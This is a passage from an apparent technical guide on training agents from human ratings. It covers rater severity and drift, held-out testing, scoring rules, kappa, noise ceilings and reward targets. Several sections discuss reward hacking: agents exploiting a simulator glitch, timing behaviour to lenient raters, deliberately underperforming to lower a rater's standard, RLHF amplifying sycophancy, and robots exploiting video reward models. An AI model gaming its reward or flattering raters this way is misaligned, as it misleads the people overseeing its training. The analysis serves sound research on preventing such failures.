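Rose and colleagues tested eight choices for White and colleagues' method, using simulated raters and three simulated robots. They chose k = 1 for the noise setting, two hidden layers and a learning rate of 0.0005. They also chose an arctangent activation function, the AdamW training algorithm, and 5% dropout, which switches off a random twentieth of the network's units during training. With two grades, these settings outperformed the original ones on all three robots, most clearly on Cheetah.

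Rose and colleagues call the study a work in progress, and some of its individual choices have little support. On the walker with six grades, the recommended learning rate gave a return of 583, while a rate of 0.0003 gave 791. With the original rating formula, 5% dropout beat no dropout in only four of six tests. The return for Cheetah with two grades ranged from about 130 in one experiment to 584 in another. This suggests that the settings interact and that choosing each one separately may miss the best combination.

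The recommended k also predicts ratings poorly. With six equal intervals and k = 1, the best clip in the dataset has only a 22% chance of the top grade. A reward function can still learn the right order from such a flat model, but anyone who needs rating probabilities should estimate the discrimination from the data.

They also tried a new rating formula that replaces the exponent with −k(R̃ − mᵢ)², where mᵢ is the midpoint of interval i. Expanding both formulas shows that the two are identical when the intervals are equal. With unequal intervals, the discriminations stay the same but the thresholds move towards the wider interval. For example, with two grades and a boundary at 0.8, the midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9, so the threshold falls to 0.65. The upper grade is then the most likely one for clips between 0.65 and 0.8, although they lie in the lower grade's interval. If the good grade is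 rare and its interval is narrow, the new formula predicts it too often.

### Signs that the fit has failed

*Disordered thresholds*, such as a b₃ below b₂, can occur because a rater really avoids a grade or because the grade has only three or four ratings. Counting the ratings usually shows which. If there are too few, pulling the rater's thresholds more strongly towards the group's fixes the problem.

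*Severity that follows the agent's version* is more worrying. In Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's separate fits, the same rater's severity varied noticeably between sources of summaries, though some estimates were based on very few ratings. This could reflect taste, noise or the different zero points of the fits. If a rater of the runner seems to become harsher with each new version, the builder should check the anchors' grades. If they haven't fallen, the model has probably overestimated the runner's improvement and offset the excess by raising the rater's estimated severity. If the rater instead seems to become more lenient while the anchors' grades stay level, the model has probably attributed part of a real improvement to leniency.

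*Rater parameters can absorb differences in clip quality* even within a single round. If the clips were assigned to raters at random, every rater's clips should have about the same average predicted return. A large difference means either that the assignment wasn't random or that the fit has split the grades arbitrarily between the network and the severities. Another sign of an arbitrary split is a severity that changes a lot between random starts while the loss hardly changes.

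Some failures come from the shape of the data. The standard tools of item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, suit exams with many people and fairly few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few AI models and many questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods, including Bayesian sampling and a neural network, across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes became infeasible on large datasets. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few AI models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution.

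Five raters and 680 clips make a similarly lopsided table, and the runner's clips may form two clusters, falls and runs. Jiang and colleagues did not simulate raters, so their results cannot show how many raters a project needs. A builder can find out by simulating the project's own plan, which means inventing qualities, severities and thresholds, generating 1,000 ratings from them, and running the full fitting procedure. If the procedure can't recover a severity difference of half a grade from data that match the model perfectly, the plan needs more shared clips before real people start rating.

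## Testing the predictor against ratings it has not seen

A large network can memorise 1,000 ratings, so a builder has to test the predictor on ratings it was not fitted to. Which ratings to hold out depends on what the builder wants to claim.

| Held out | Claim the test supports | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at random | The model can fill gaps in the existing data | Crude overfitting |
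| Whole trajectories | It can predict these raters' grades of new clips | Memorised clips |
| Whole raters | It can predict the grades of new people | Habits and tastes peculiar to the original panel |
| Later time blocks | It can predict next week's grades | Drift |
| Later versions of the agent | It can judge behaviour that the agent has yet to learn | Rewards that don't extend to new movements |

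The held-out trajectories should be whole recordings. Two clips cut from the same run show the same gait, so training a network on one also exposes it to much of what is in the other.

A new rater's severity is unknown at first, so a test on new raters should report two results, one with the group's average settings and one after each new rater has graded a few clips. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, ran this kind of test on ten public data sets with about 20,000 raters. For attractiveness ratings of faces, using 20 ratings from a new person raised the average correlation between the model's predictions and that person's other ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. When the faces were also new to the model, the 20 ratings still helped, but the correlations were much lower, at 0.416 without them and 0.441 with them.

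### Why a random split hides drift

Suppose a rater becomes a quarter of a grade harsher each round, so that severity rises from 0 in the first round to 1 in the fifth. Each grade also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, which adds 0.49 to any model's mean squared error.

If we hold out ratings at random, a model with one fixed severity estimates it at about 0.5, and drift adds 0.125 to the model's error. If we train the model on the first four rounds and test it on the fifth, it estimates severity at 0.375, which is 0.625 too lenient for the fifth round, and drift adds 0.39. The random split therefore shows about a third of the error that drift causes in predicting a new round. If the model has a separate severity for each round, drift adds no error on the random split, because the training data include every round. To predict the fifth round, that model has to reuse the fourth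 round's severity, and drift then adds 0.06.

The Netflix competition's test set avoided this problem because each user's test ratings came later than their training ratings (Koren, *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, 2009). The order mattered because the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004.

Testing on one later block of ratings isn't enough, though. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, compared random and time-ordered tests of models that predict clicks on advertisements. For logistic regression, the calibration error on the random split was 55–62% of the error on the first day after training. For two neural networks, the ratio varied a lot between training runs, and log loss was worse on the random split than on some later days. Calibration error also did not grow steadily with time. A builder with five rounds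 of ratings can train on the first two and test on the third, then train on the first three and test on the fourth, and so on. *Time to Split* (2025) found that different splits ranked recommender models differently, so the choice of split can also affect which model scores best.

Later ratings usually come from a later version of the agent, so the predictor could do poorly on them because the rater has changed or because the agent behaves differently. Anchor clips help separate these causes. Errors on old clips suggest that the rater has changed, while errors only on new clips suggest that the reward function doesn't extend to the new behaviour.

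### What each score rewards

Log loss, the cross-entropy averaged over the test ratings, is the natural main score for a model that returns probabilities. It is *proper*, meaning that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. It depends only on the probability the model assigned to the observed grade.

The *ranked probability score* (RPS) takes account of the order of the grades. For K grades,

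RPS = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [P(grade ≤ i) − O(i)]²

where O(i) is 1 if the observed grade is i or lower and 0 otherwise, and the sum leaves out the top grade. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, recommends it for grading medical images. Suppose a clip gets the lowest of three grades. One model gave the grades probabilities of 1/4, 3/4 and 0, and another gave 1/4, 0 and 3/4. Log loss is the same for both, but the RPS is 9/32 for the first and 9/16 for the second, which put its mistake further away. (Galdran prints 1/8 and 1/4, which don't follow from the formula.)

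RPS can also give a better score to a forecast that assigned less probability to the observed grade. If the middle of three grades is observed, probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 score 0.090, while 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 score a worse 0.1025. Galdran proposes averaging the absolute differences and then squaring the result, which reverses this ranking. The new score isn't proper, although Galdran classes it as proper. When the three grades are equally likely, the correct forecast of one third each scores 0.20 on average, while complete certainty about the middle grade scores 0.17, so using this score would reward overconfidence.

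In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) argues against using RPS at all. No single outcome can show which of two forecasts was better, and in simulations log loss identified the true probabilities faster than RPS. But real models never supply the true probabilities, and proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently. For the runner, we would choose between models by log loss, and also report RPS if confusing a fall with a sprint is a worse error than confusing neighbouring grades.

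A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of the clips it gives a 30% chance of a 3 or better, about 30% should get one. As Galdran points out, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if 60% of people have a disease and it gives everyone a 60% chance of having it. Pooling can also hide errors, because a model whose predictions are too high for a severe rater and too low for a lenient one may look calibrated overall. Calibration should therefore be checked for each rater and each round. In Liu's study, recalibrating the models moved log loss and the usual summary of calibration error in opposite directions in 9 of 48 cases.

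*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between a predicted grade and the observed one. It is easy to interpret, but the median minimises it, so a predictor that ignores the clip can score better than one that uses it. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (Gupta, 2026) reports an example from film ratings. Predicting each user's median rating for every film gave an error of 0.817, while a regression that used the films' genres gave a worse error of 0.845, although only the regression could rank one film above another.

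*Rank correlation* measures only how well the predictions match the order of the actual ratings, so a predictor that is one grade too high everywhere can still score 1. The builder should compute the correlation separately for each rater, because in pooled data a model can score higher just by predicting lower ratings for harsh raters.

### High agreement, low kappa

*Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for chance as ordinary kappa does, but weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

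κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of clips that the model grades i and the rater grades j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if the model and the rater each used every grade as often as they actually did, but independently of each other.

Suppose that, late in training, a rater gives 90 of 100 clips a 4 and the other ten a 3. The model also gives ten 3s, but only two of them are for clips the rater gave a 3. The two agree on 84 clips. By chance they would agree on 82 and disagree on 18, so kappa is 1 − 16/18 = 0.11. A model that always predicts a 4 agrees on 90 clips and has a kappa of 0. If the model and the rater had both used the two grades equally often, 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

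Both figures are correct. The predictor matches most grades but can't identify the weaker runs. Chance-corrected scores can mislead when one grade dominates, so *Exposía* (2026), a study of student writing, emphasises raw weighted agreement for its most skewed criteria.

The choice of weights also affects kappa. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters agreed exactly on five of seven items and differed by one grade on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, and changing one rating would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87. A builder should choose the weights before seeing the results.

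### The ceiling that noise sets

Even a perfect predictor of quality will disagree with a noisy rater. To find the limit, treat the grade as a number and write it as g = T + E. T is the average grade this rater would give the clip over many viewings, and E is rating noise. If the noise on two viewings is independent and equally large, the correlation between the two grades equals the reliability defined earlier:

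ρ = var(T) / [var(T) + var(E)]

A predictor f that knows only the clip cannot anticipate E, so it can follow the grade only through T:

corr(f, g) = corr(f, T) × √ρ

The first factor is at most 1, so if a rater's repeat correlation is 0.64, we can't expect any predictor of quality to correlate above √0.64 = 0.8 with a single rating. This ceiling is higher than the repeat correlation because rater noise affects both grades in a repeat, but only the rating when we compare a prediction with a rating.

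The ceiling on the predictor's correlation with the ratings is the square root of ρ, not ρ itself. In one of Higashi's face experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.338 with people's judgements, which had a split-half reliability of 0.309. The correlation was higher than the reliability but still below the ceiling of 0.56, the square root of 0.309.

The calculation assumes that the test clips vary in quality as much as the repeated clips did, and that the test set is large. With 100 ratings and a true correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so sampling error could easily produce an observed 0.84.

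*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) extends the ceiling to averages of several raters when some clips have more ratings, or noisier ones, than others. The method estimates the error variance of each clip's average from the spread of its ratings, then subtracts the mean error variance from the total variance. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. For a program that predicts the sound quality of speech, the correlation was 0.873 against a ceiling of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.392 against a ceiling of 0.701, so noisy ratings explained only part of the poor result.

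This version assumes that raters' errors are independent of each other. Cumlin reports error covariances below 10⁻¹⁸ on four data sets, which is too small for covariances estimated from real ratings. The calculation probably gave zero by construction, so it doesn't test the assumption. Errors that raters share, for example because they all rated the clips in the same order, would raise the estimated ceiling.

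A predictor can exceed the ceiling if it uses information beyond the clip. Suppose quality contributes 0.64 of the variance in a rater's grades, drift 0.16 and noise 0.20. If the repeats are far enough apart for the rater's standard to have changed unpredictably, the repeat correlation is 0.64 and the ceiling for a predictor of quality is √0.64 = 0.8. A predictor that also uses the rater's current severity can reach √(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.89. If the rater repeats clips within minutes, drift affects both grades alike, so the repeat correlation is 0.80 and the calculated ceiling rises to 0.89. A builder should therefore report the time between repeats along with the ceiling.

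The correlation between two different raters sets a different limit, which applies to a predictor of what raters have in common and can be very low. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), the estimated reliability of one person's rating of how safe a street looks was 0.138, which gives a limit of about 0.37. With ten ratings per image, the limit rises to 0.78.

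### How many raters is a predictor worth?

A correlation of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own. *Rater equivalence*, from *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, turns a score into the number of people whose combined ratings would predict a further rater equally well. A builder can calculate it from clips that several people have graded:

1. Set aside one rater's grade for each clip, and score the model's probabilities against it.
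2. Take the grades of k other raters, turn them into a forecast, and score that forecast against the same grade.
3. Repeat with different raters set aside, and average the scores for each k.
4. Find the k at which the human panel matches the model, interpolating between whole numbers.

The predictor is scored against one rater at a time because a majority vote hides how much raters disagree. If 60% of people would call a clip good, a model that always predicts "good" agrees with 60% of them, but it would match the majority vote of a large panel nearly every time.

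The comparison also depends on the method for turning the panel's grades into a forecast. The paper's combiner bases its forecast on which label usually followed the same grades on other items. If two positive labels and one negative were followed by another positive 90% of the time, it forecasts a 90% chance of a positive. A cruder rule that uses the raw share of labels is overconfident with small panels, which makes the model look better by comparison. For example, votes on the website Reddit predicted people's preferences between two images about as well as 2.39 raters under the paper's combiner, but 11.41 under the cruder rule.

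In the paper's other cases, a classifier of personal attacks was equivalent to 4.24 raters before calibration and 7.63 after. A classifier of news credibility was equivalent to 0.48 raters, roughly what we would get by asking one person about half the items and using the overall average for the rest. Each added rater improves the prediction less than the one before. On one emotion data set in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), the first human label reduced the log loss in predicting another rater's label by 0.583, and the second reduced it by a further 0.221.

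The combiner treats raters as anonymous, so it has no information about which of them is severe. If the model has that information, part of its apparent worth comes from it, and a fair comparison would give the combiner the same information. The method also assumes that labels reflect what raters think, and that the kinds of item stay the same after deployment. The second assumption fails continually while an agent is in training, because its behaviour keeps changing.

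If correlation is the score and the raters are interchangeable, there is a shortcut. Let two raters correlate at ρ, and let the model correlate at r with a single rater. The model is then worth

k = r²(1 − ρ) / [ρ(ρ − r²)]

raters. When r = ρ, this gives exactly one.

### When standard scores hide poor labels and poor models

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows how misleading such a comparison can be. It used ratings of mathematics lesson videos by 63 experts who had passed certification exams and attended regular calibration meetings. Two experts' ratings of the quality of teachers' explanations correlated at only 0.27, while predictions from language models trained on transcripts and ratings correlated with an expert's ratings at 0.46. Such models exceeded the correlation between experts on all 13 parts of the rating form.

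The 0.46 is equivalent to about ten experts by the shortcut above, and it doesn't look suspicious because it is below the ceiling of √0.27 = 0.52. But Hardy also measured how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between teachers. For explanations, the share was 0.15 in the human ratings and 0.00 in the models' ratings. Hardy concludes that the models had found speech patterns that accompany high ratings but are not specific to good explanations. The human labels were poor too, since 0.15 is very low.

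The study also estimated how dependable ratings would be if a school used the models alongside people. In one example, an administrator who observed two lessons with help from the trained models would produce ratings as dependable as those of two administrators observing five lessons each. GPT models that worked from prompts alone would make the ratings less dependable. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.12 or less and, according to a model of rater bias, were harsher on Black teachers relative to White ones.

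Hardy also corrected the correlations between people and models for unreliability, dividing each by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The correction is less convincing here because some of the models' reliabilities were close to zero, which makes the divisor close to zero too.

A similar check for the runner is to compare predicted grades for different clips of the same version. If human grades separate the versions consistently and predicted grades don't, the predictor has learned something other than what makes a version good. An evaluation should also report errors separately for each kind of judgement. Cong and colleagues did this, counting a judgement as hard if it was further than the median from the fitted model. For factual consistency, 75% of judgements were hard for language models and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

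### An order of comparison

A complicated model should have to beat simpler ones on the same held-out ratings. Koren starts with a simple model of film ratings, which takes the average rating and adjusts it for the film and the user. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe gives 0.3 less than average, the model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9. Koren then lets both adjustments change over time.

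For the runner, we can start with a constant forecast, which gives each grade its overall share, and then use each rater's own shares. The next three models use quality alone, quality with the rater's habits, and quality with habits that change over time. Suppose that quality contributes 0.8 to the variance of the grades, severity 0.2, drift 0.1 and noise 0.4, and that all four are independent. If every model estimated its parts perfectly, the results would be as follows.

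| Prediction uses | Mean squared error | Correlation with grades | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.5 | – | – |
| Rater mean | 1.3 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.7 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Quality and rater | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Quality, rater and time | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The rater mean predicts ratings better than the constant if people use the scale differently or saw clips of different quality, but it contains no information about any clip. In a small example from Gupta, knowing a user's mean cuts the mean squared error from 1.25 to 0.25, yet the predictions put pairs of items in the right order no more often than chance.

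Predictions based on quality have to beat a constant prediction to show that the reward function has learned anything about the clips. Once the model includes rater habits, it should be compared with each rater's mean, which can be hard to beat. For ratings of coats, Gupta found a mean absolute error of 0.923 when predicting each user's median rating and 0.914 when using a regression on the coats' features. But the regression ordered 64% of pairs correctly, against 50% for the median.

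Gupta also shuffled the ratings within each user's history, which keeps the user's average and spread but breaks the link between ratings and items. The regression's error rose by 0.215 for coats and by only 0.019 for films. A builder can run the same test by shuffling each rater's grades within a round and refitting the model. If the held-out predictions hardly get worse, the original predictions depended mostly on the rater's habits.

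If a model predicts ratings better when it includes the rater as well as quality, the gain could come from the rater's severity, use of the scale or taste. Higashi's results isolate taste better because they use a correlation computed separately for each person, which severity doesn't affect. For artworks, with 100 ratings from each person, letting the model weight shared features differently for each person raised that correlation by 0.123. Also letting people differ in which end of a feature they prefer raised it by another 0.021.

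If the test ratings came later than the training ratings, a gain from adding time shows that the rater's habits changed in a way the model could predict. It does not show that the model estimates the runner's quality any better. In the table, the last two steps raise the correlation with grades but lower the correlation with quality, because the predicted grade increasingly reflects the rater's severity.

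The builder can avoid this by using the predicted return R instead of the predicted grade. But R needs a separate test, because a model can predict grades well even when a change in R comes from a difference between raters and not from a change in the agent. A better test is to take pairs of clips that a held-out rater graded in the same round and count how often R ranks them in the same order as the rater did. The rater's severity affects both grades equally, so predicting it doesn't improve the result.

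That test still can't detect a mistake that every rater makes. Where part of the task has an objective measure, such as distance covered or number of falls, the builder should also compare R with that measure.

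## Using predicted ratings to train an agent

The fitted model gives several numbers for each new clip, and a builder has to choose which one the agent should maximise. One is the predicted return R, which excludes rater effects such as severity and drift. Another is the expected grade from a *reference rater*, an imaginary person with a severity of zero and the group's thresholds. A third is the expected grade from the actual rater, which includes that person's severity at the time.

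### Choosing what to maximise

Suppose the reference rater has discrimination a = 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The expected grade on the 0–4 scale then rises with quality as follows.

| Quality R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected grade | 2.00 | 2.98 | 3.71 | 3.95 | 3.99 |

The first unit of improvement raises the expected grade by almost a full grade, but the last raises it by only 0.04. An agent trained on the expected grade therefore has little incentive to improve once it performs well, whereas training on R rewards each unit of improvement equally.

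The flattening also changes how the agent treats risk. Suppose one policy always produces runs of quality 2, while another produces quality 4 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The second has a higher average R (2.25 against 2) but a lower average expected grade (3.25 against 3.71). The preference reverses near the bottom of the scale, so an untrained agent would learn to take risks. A policy that always produces quality −2 gets an average expected grade of 0.29, while one that alternates between −0.5 and −4 gets 0.75 despite being worse on average.

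However, the ceiling limits the damage from extreme errors. Suppose the reward network wrongly gives a return of 40 to a simulator glitch, and a policy triggers the glitch in one run out of ten and otherwise produces quality 0. Its average R is 4, higher than that of an honest policy that always produces quality 3, but its average expected grade is 2.2, compared with 3.95 for the honest policy. The ceiling doesn't help if the agent can trigger the glitch on every run.

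The actual rater's grade is the worst training target. A clip of quality 1 gets 3.71 from a lenient rater with severity −1 but 2.00 from a severe rater with severity 1, who would give 3.71 only to a clip of quality 3. Meeting the lenient rater therefore raises the agent's grade as much as two units of quality would. If the builder assigns raters at random, this only adds noise, but a household robot could learn to vacuum when the more lenient parent is home. If a rater's standard follows the agent's recent performance, the agent could also gain by performing worse for a while to lower that standard.

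For most projects we would train on R and cap extreme values. The reference rater's grade is a reasonable target when avoiding bad runs matters more than producing excellent ones, but it is better to choose that attitude to risk deliberately than to inherit it from the thresholds. Even a robot that serves one person should learn that person's taste and ignore how harshly they grade and how tired they are.

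### What the training experiments found

Three groups have trained agents on ratings and reported how well the agents performed. Most of their experiments measured success with a *hidden reward*, a score built into the task that human raters never saw. When programs stood in for human raters, they calculated their ratings from this score, so agents trained on those ratings were tested on the same score used to produce them.

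| Experiment | Who rated | How success was measured |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues: Walker, Quadruped | A program | Hidden reward |
| White and colleagues: Cheetah, Swimmer | 14 people | Hidden reward |
| White and colleagues: Hopper backflip | 6 people | Researchers watched videos |
| Kharyal and colleagues: offline and online tests of R4 | A program | Hidden reward |
| Kharyal and colleagues: Reacher, Hopper | 8 people | Hidden reward |
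| Yu and colleagues: STEADY | 90 online workers | Hidden reward, on a real robot |

White and colleagues' synthetic experiments used 1,000 ratings for the two-legged Walker and 2,000 for the four-legged Quadruped, with ten runs per setting. Ratings with five or six grades outperformed the same number of comparisons on Walker, as did ratings with two or three grades on Quadruped.

In the user study's Cheetah and Swimmer tasks, with seven participants each, agents trained on ratings did about as well as or better than those trained on comparisons. Participants spent equal time on the two methods, but at the average speeds recorded, they would give about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons in half an hour, so the result doesn't show that one rating is as useful for training as one comparison.

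In Cheetah, the agent trained on one participant's ratings finished below −10, while most of the others finished above 20. The paper suggests that some participants misunderstood the task, and it includes a second plot of only the three best participants, for whom training on ratings consistently performed better. This plot is weak evidence because the researchers chose the participants after seeing their results. For the Hopper backflip, which has no built-in reward, the researchers watched the best policy from each method and preferred the one trained on ratings.

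Kharyal and colleagues first tested R4, their ranking method, offline on a fixed set of clips that a program had rated without error. On each of three tasks, R4 either learned faster than White and colleagues' method or reached a higher final return (five runs per task, p < 0.03). In the online tests, the agent received new simulated ratings as it learned. R4 learned significantly faster than all four rival methods on three of six tasks and reached a higher final return on four. Three of the rivals used comparisons between pairs of clips. Each comparison counted as one label, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to provide the same number of labels.

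In the human study, seven people rated Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target, and six rated Hopper (five of the eight participants did both). The researchers trained five reward functions on each person's 100 ratings, and a separate agent on each reward function. On Reacher, the average final return was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the older method. On Hopper, it was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. All four p-values, for final return and learning speed on each task, were below 0.006. The printed statistics for Reacher fit a test on five values per method, although seven people took part. It is unclear what each value represents, but the differences are large.

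Yu and colleagues tested STEADY, their method for rescaling scores, by training 45 models per condition and running each one ten times on the real robot arm. Models trained with STEADY earned 5.12 points more than those trained on raw scores and, as mentioned earlier, 4.22 more than those trained on "good" or "bad" feedback. A successful button press was worth 10 points, so a gain of 4.22 could mean up to four more successes in ten attempts, but the paper doesn't report success rates. Because the recordings all came from one policy, the experiment doesn't show how well STEADY works on ratings of an agent that keeps changing.

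A hidden reward makes results easy to compare, but human raters may value different things. If a participant prefers a smooth hop to a long one, an agent that learns this preference perfectly will look like a failure when scored on the hidden reward. Kharyal and colleagues reduced this risk by telling participants which behaviour counted as good, but this also makes agreement with the hidden reward less surprising. None of the three papers reports what raters thought of the agents trained on their ratings, which is what a builder would most want to know. Asking participants to grade the finished agents, without saying which method produced each one, would answer this question with little extra work.

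Raters may also disagree with the researchers, which simulated ratings cannot show. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, cites a language study in which the researchers and their hired raters agreed on only 38% of judgements in one task and 46% in another. The researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of a small sample. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested on people other than their authors.

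### Steering the policy with the rating classes

In all these methods, ratings affect the agent only through a reward. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, also use the rated clips to change the policy directly. They keep the reward from White and colleagues' method and add a term that pushes the agent away from behaviour with low grades:

1. Sort the rated clips by grade, and set aside those with the top grade.
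2. Summarise the states and actions in each remaining group by a normal distribution, and do the same for the current policy's clips.
3. Measure how far the policy's distribution is from each group's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. Change the policy to increase both the predicted return and these distances, with the greatest weight on the lowest grade. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06.

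The method had a higher average return than the older one in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of grades, covering six simulated tasks and three to six grades, with ten runs for each combination. The gain on Cheetah with three grades was 60%, from 163 to 261. The largest reported gain, 226% on Quadruped with five grades, is probably a copying error, because the table gives exactly the same return and standard error (742.05 ± 50.99) for Walker with four grades. The paper measures success by a hidden reward and describes no human raters.

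Its formulas also contradict its description. The update subtracts the KL terms while maximising return, which on its own would pull the policy towards the bad clips. The printed KL formula has a second sign error, in the term for the distance between averages. Together, the formulas push the policy's average behaviour away from the bad clips but pull its spread towards theirs. Anyone using the method would need to derive the signs again.

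Even with the right signs, the method reintroduces the rater severity and drift that the reward model removed, because it groups clips by their raw grades. If a severe rater gives a competent run a 1, the agent learns to avoid competent running. A builder could instead group clips by the grade the reference rater would most likely give. Moving away from bad behaviour also doesn't guarantee moving towards good behaviour, since there are many ways to differ from a fall.

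### Errors that all raters share

Rater modelling compares each rater's ratings with those of other raters and with the same rater's earlier ratings. If a high kick impresses all five raters because it looks good on video, no rating differs from the rest, and the model treats the kick as a sign of quality.

Raters with different tastes can still share errors. In a hypothesis paper without data, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, and that checking whether raters agree would not reveal this. Partly shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. If the errors of any two raters correlate at 0.3, the average of five raters is only as precise as the average of 2.3 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise that figure above 3.3.

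Training can then make the error more common. Many methods maximise predicted return while penalising KL divergence from the original policy. In the ideal case, the new share of each kind of behaviour is proportional to

old share × exp(βR)

where β is the strength of the optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, a habit that raters can encourage by preferring agreement. They prove that weak optimisation makes an unwanted behaviour more common whenever it correlates positively with the learned reward under the original policy. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this means that its average reward is higher than that of everything else.

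Suppose 60% of the runner's clips are plain failures with R = 0, 30% are good runs with R = 2, and 10% are showy failures in which the runner kicks high before falling. The showy failures deserve a 0, but they get 1.5 or 2.5 because the raters share a bias in their favour.

| Strength β | Showy (R = 1.5) | Good | Showy (R = 2.5) | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 68% | 30% | 55% |
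| 3 | 7% | 93% | 60% | 40% |

At a return of 1.5, showy failures first become more common because they replace plain ones, but good runs then displace them. At a return of 2.5, showy failures come to dominate. Good runs become more common at β = 1 in both cases, so a builder who tracked only the success rate would not notice a problem.

Real training may also get stuck before it reaches the best behaviour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a mediocre reward for a bad output can slow progress by stalling the policy near that output. This can happen if the reward is above the policy's current average, even when the best output scores higher. For this reason, a runner could spend a long time perfecting its kick.

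### Evidence from optimised robots

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges from video frames whether a robot has done what it was told. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

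A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, grades videos from 1 to 5, and the researchers used its expected grade as the reward. Success rose by 5.9 points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6. An agent can therefore exploit an expected grade like any other learned reward, even though the grade cannot exceed 5.

The usual accuracy check didn't reveal the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. Most failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognise, which hid the poor result on wrong-drawer failures. Video models made these errors, but a panel of human raters with a shared weakness would affect training in the same way.

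Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested rewards learned from people's comparisons. Their planner considers 256 possible action sequences at each step, scores them with the learned reward, and acts on a weighted average of them. Harder search puts more weight on the highest-scoring sequences. For one drawer task, an author compared 300 pairs of clips without seeing their true returns, and agreed with the true order on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. The learned reward was right on 97% of held-out comparisons. Yet hard search with this reward opened the drawer in none of 20 runs. The policy the planner started from, which imitated demonstrations, opened it in all 10 of its runs. In recorded episodes of hard search, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

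The trouble came from the 55 pairs that the author could not tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, the same search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they put only the 245 decided pairs in true order, it never opened the drawer. The planner chooses between very similar plans, so it depends on the order of the pairs that people find hardest to tell apart.

This is worrying for ratings because two clips with the same grade are tied. If a rater gives 90 of 100 late clips a 4 and the rest a 3, 82% of the pairs are tied. The experiment used comparisons and a planner, so tied ratings may do less harm to a trained policy, but high agreement with the raters is clearly not enough. A reward learned from 500 simulated comparisons on the same task ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07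 with their true returns.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small bias in the human model, if chosen to do the most harm, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. However, under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the rater model should help make the inferred reward more accurate. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For ratings, this suggests that mistaking rater drift for differences in quality could do more harm than a lot of random noise.

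### Penalising uncertain predictions

A common safeguard is to train several reward networks on the same ratings and subtract a penalty where their outputs differ. The penalty should depend on how much their estimates of R differ, not on the spread of the predicted grades. That spread is mostly rating noise and is smallest at the ends of the scale, so penalising it would favour terrible runs as well as excellent ones.

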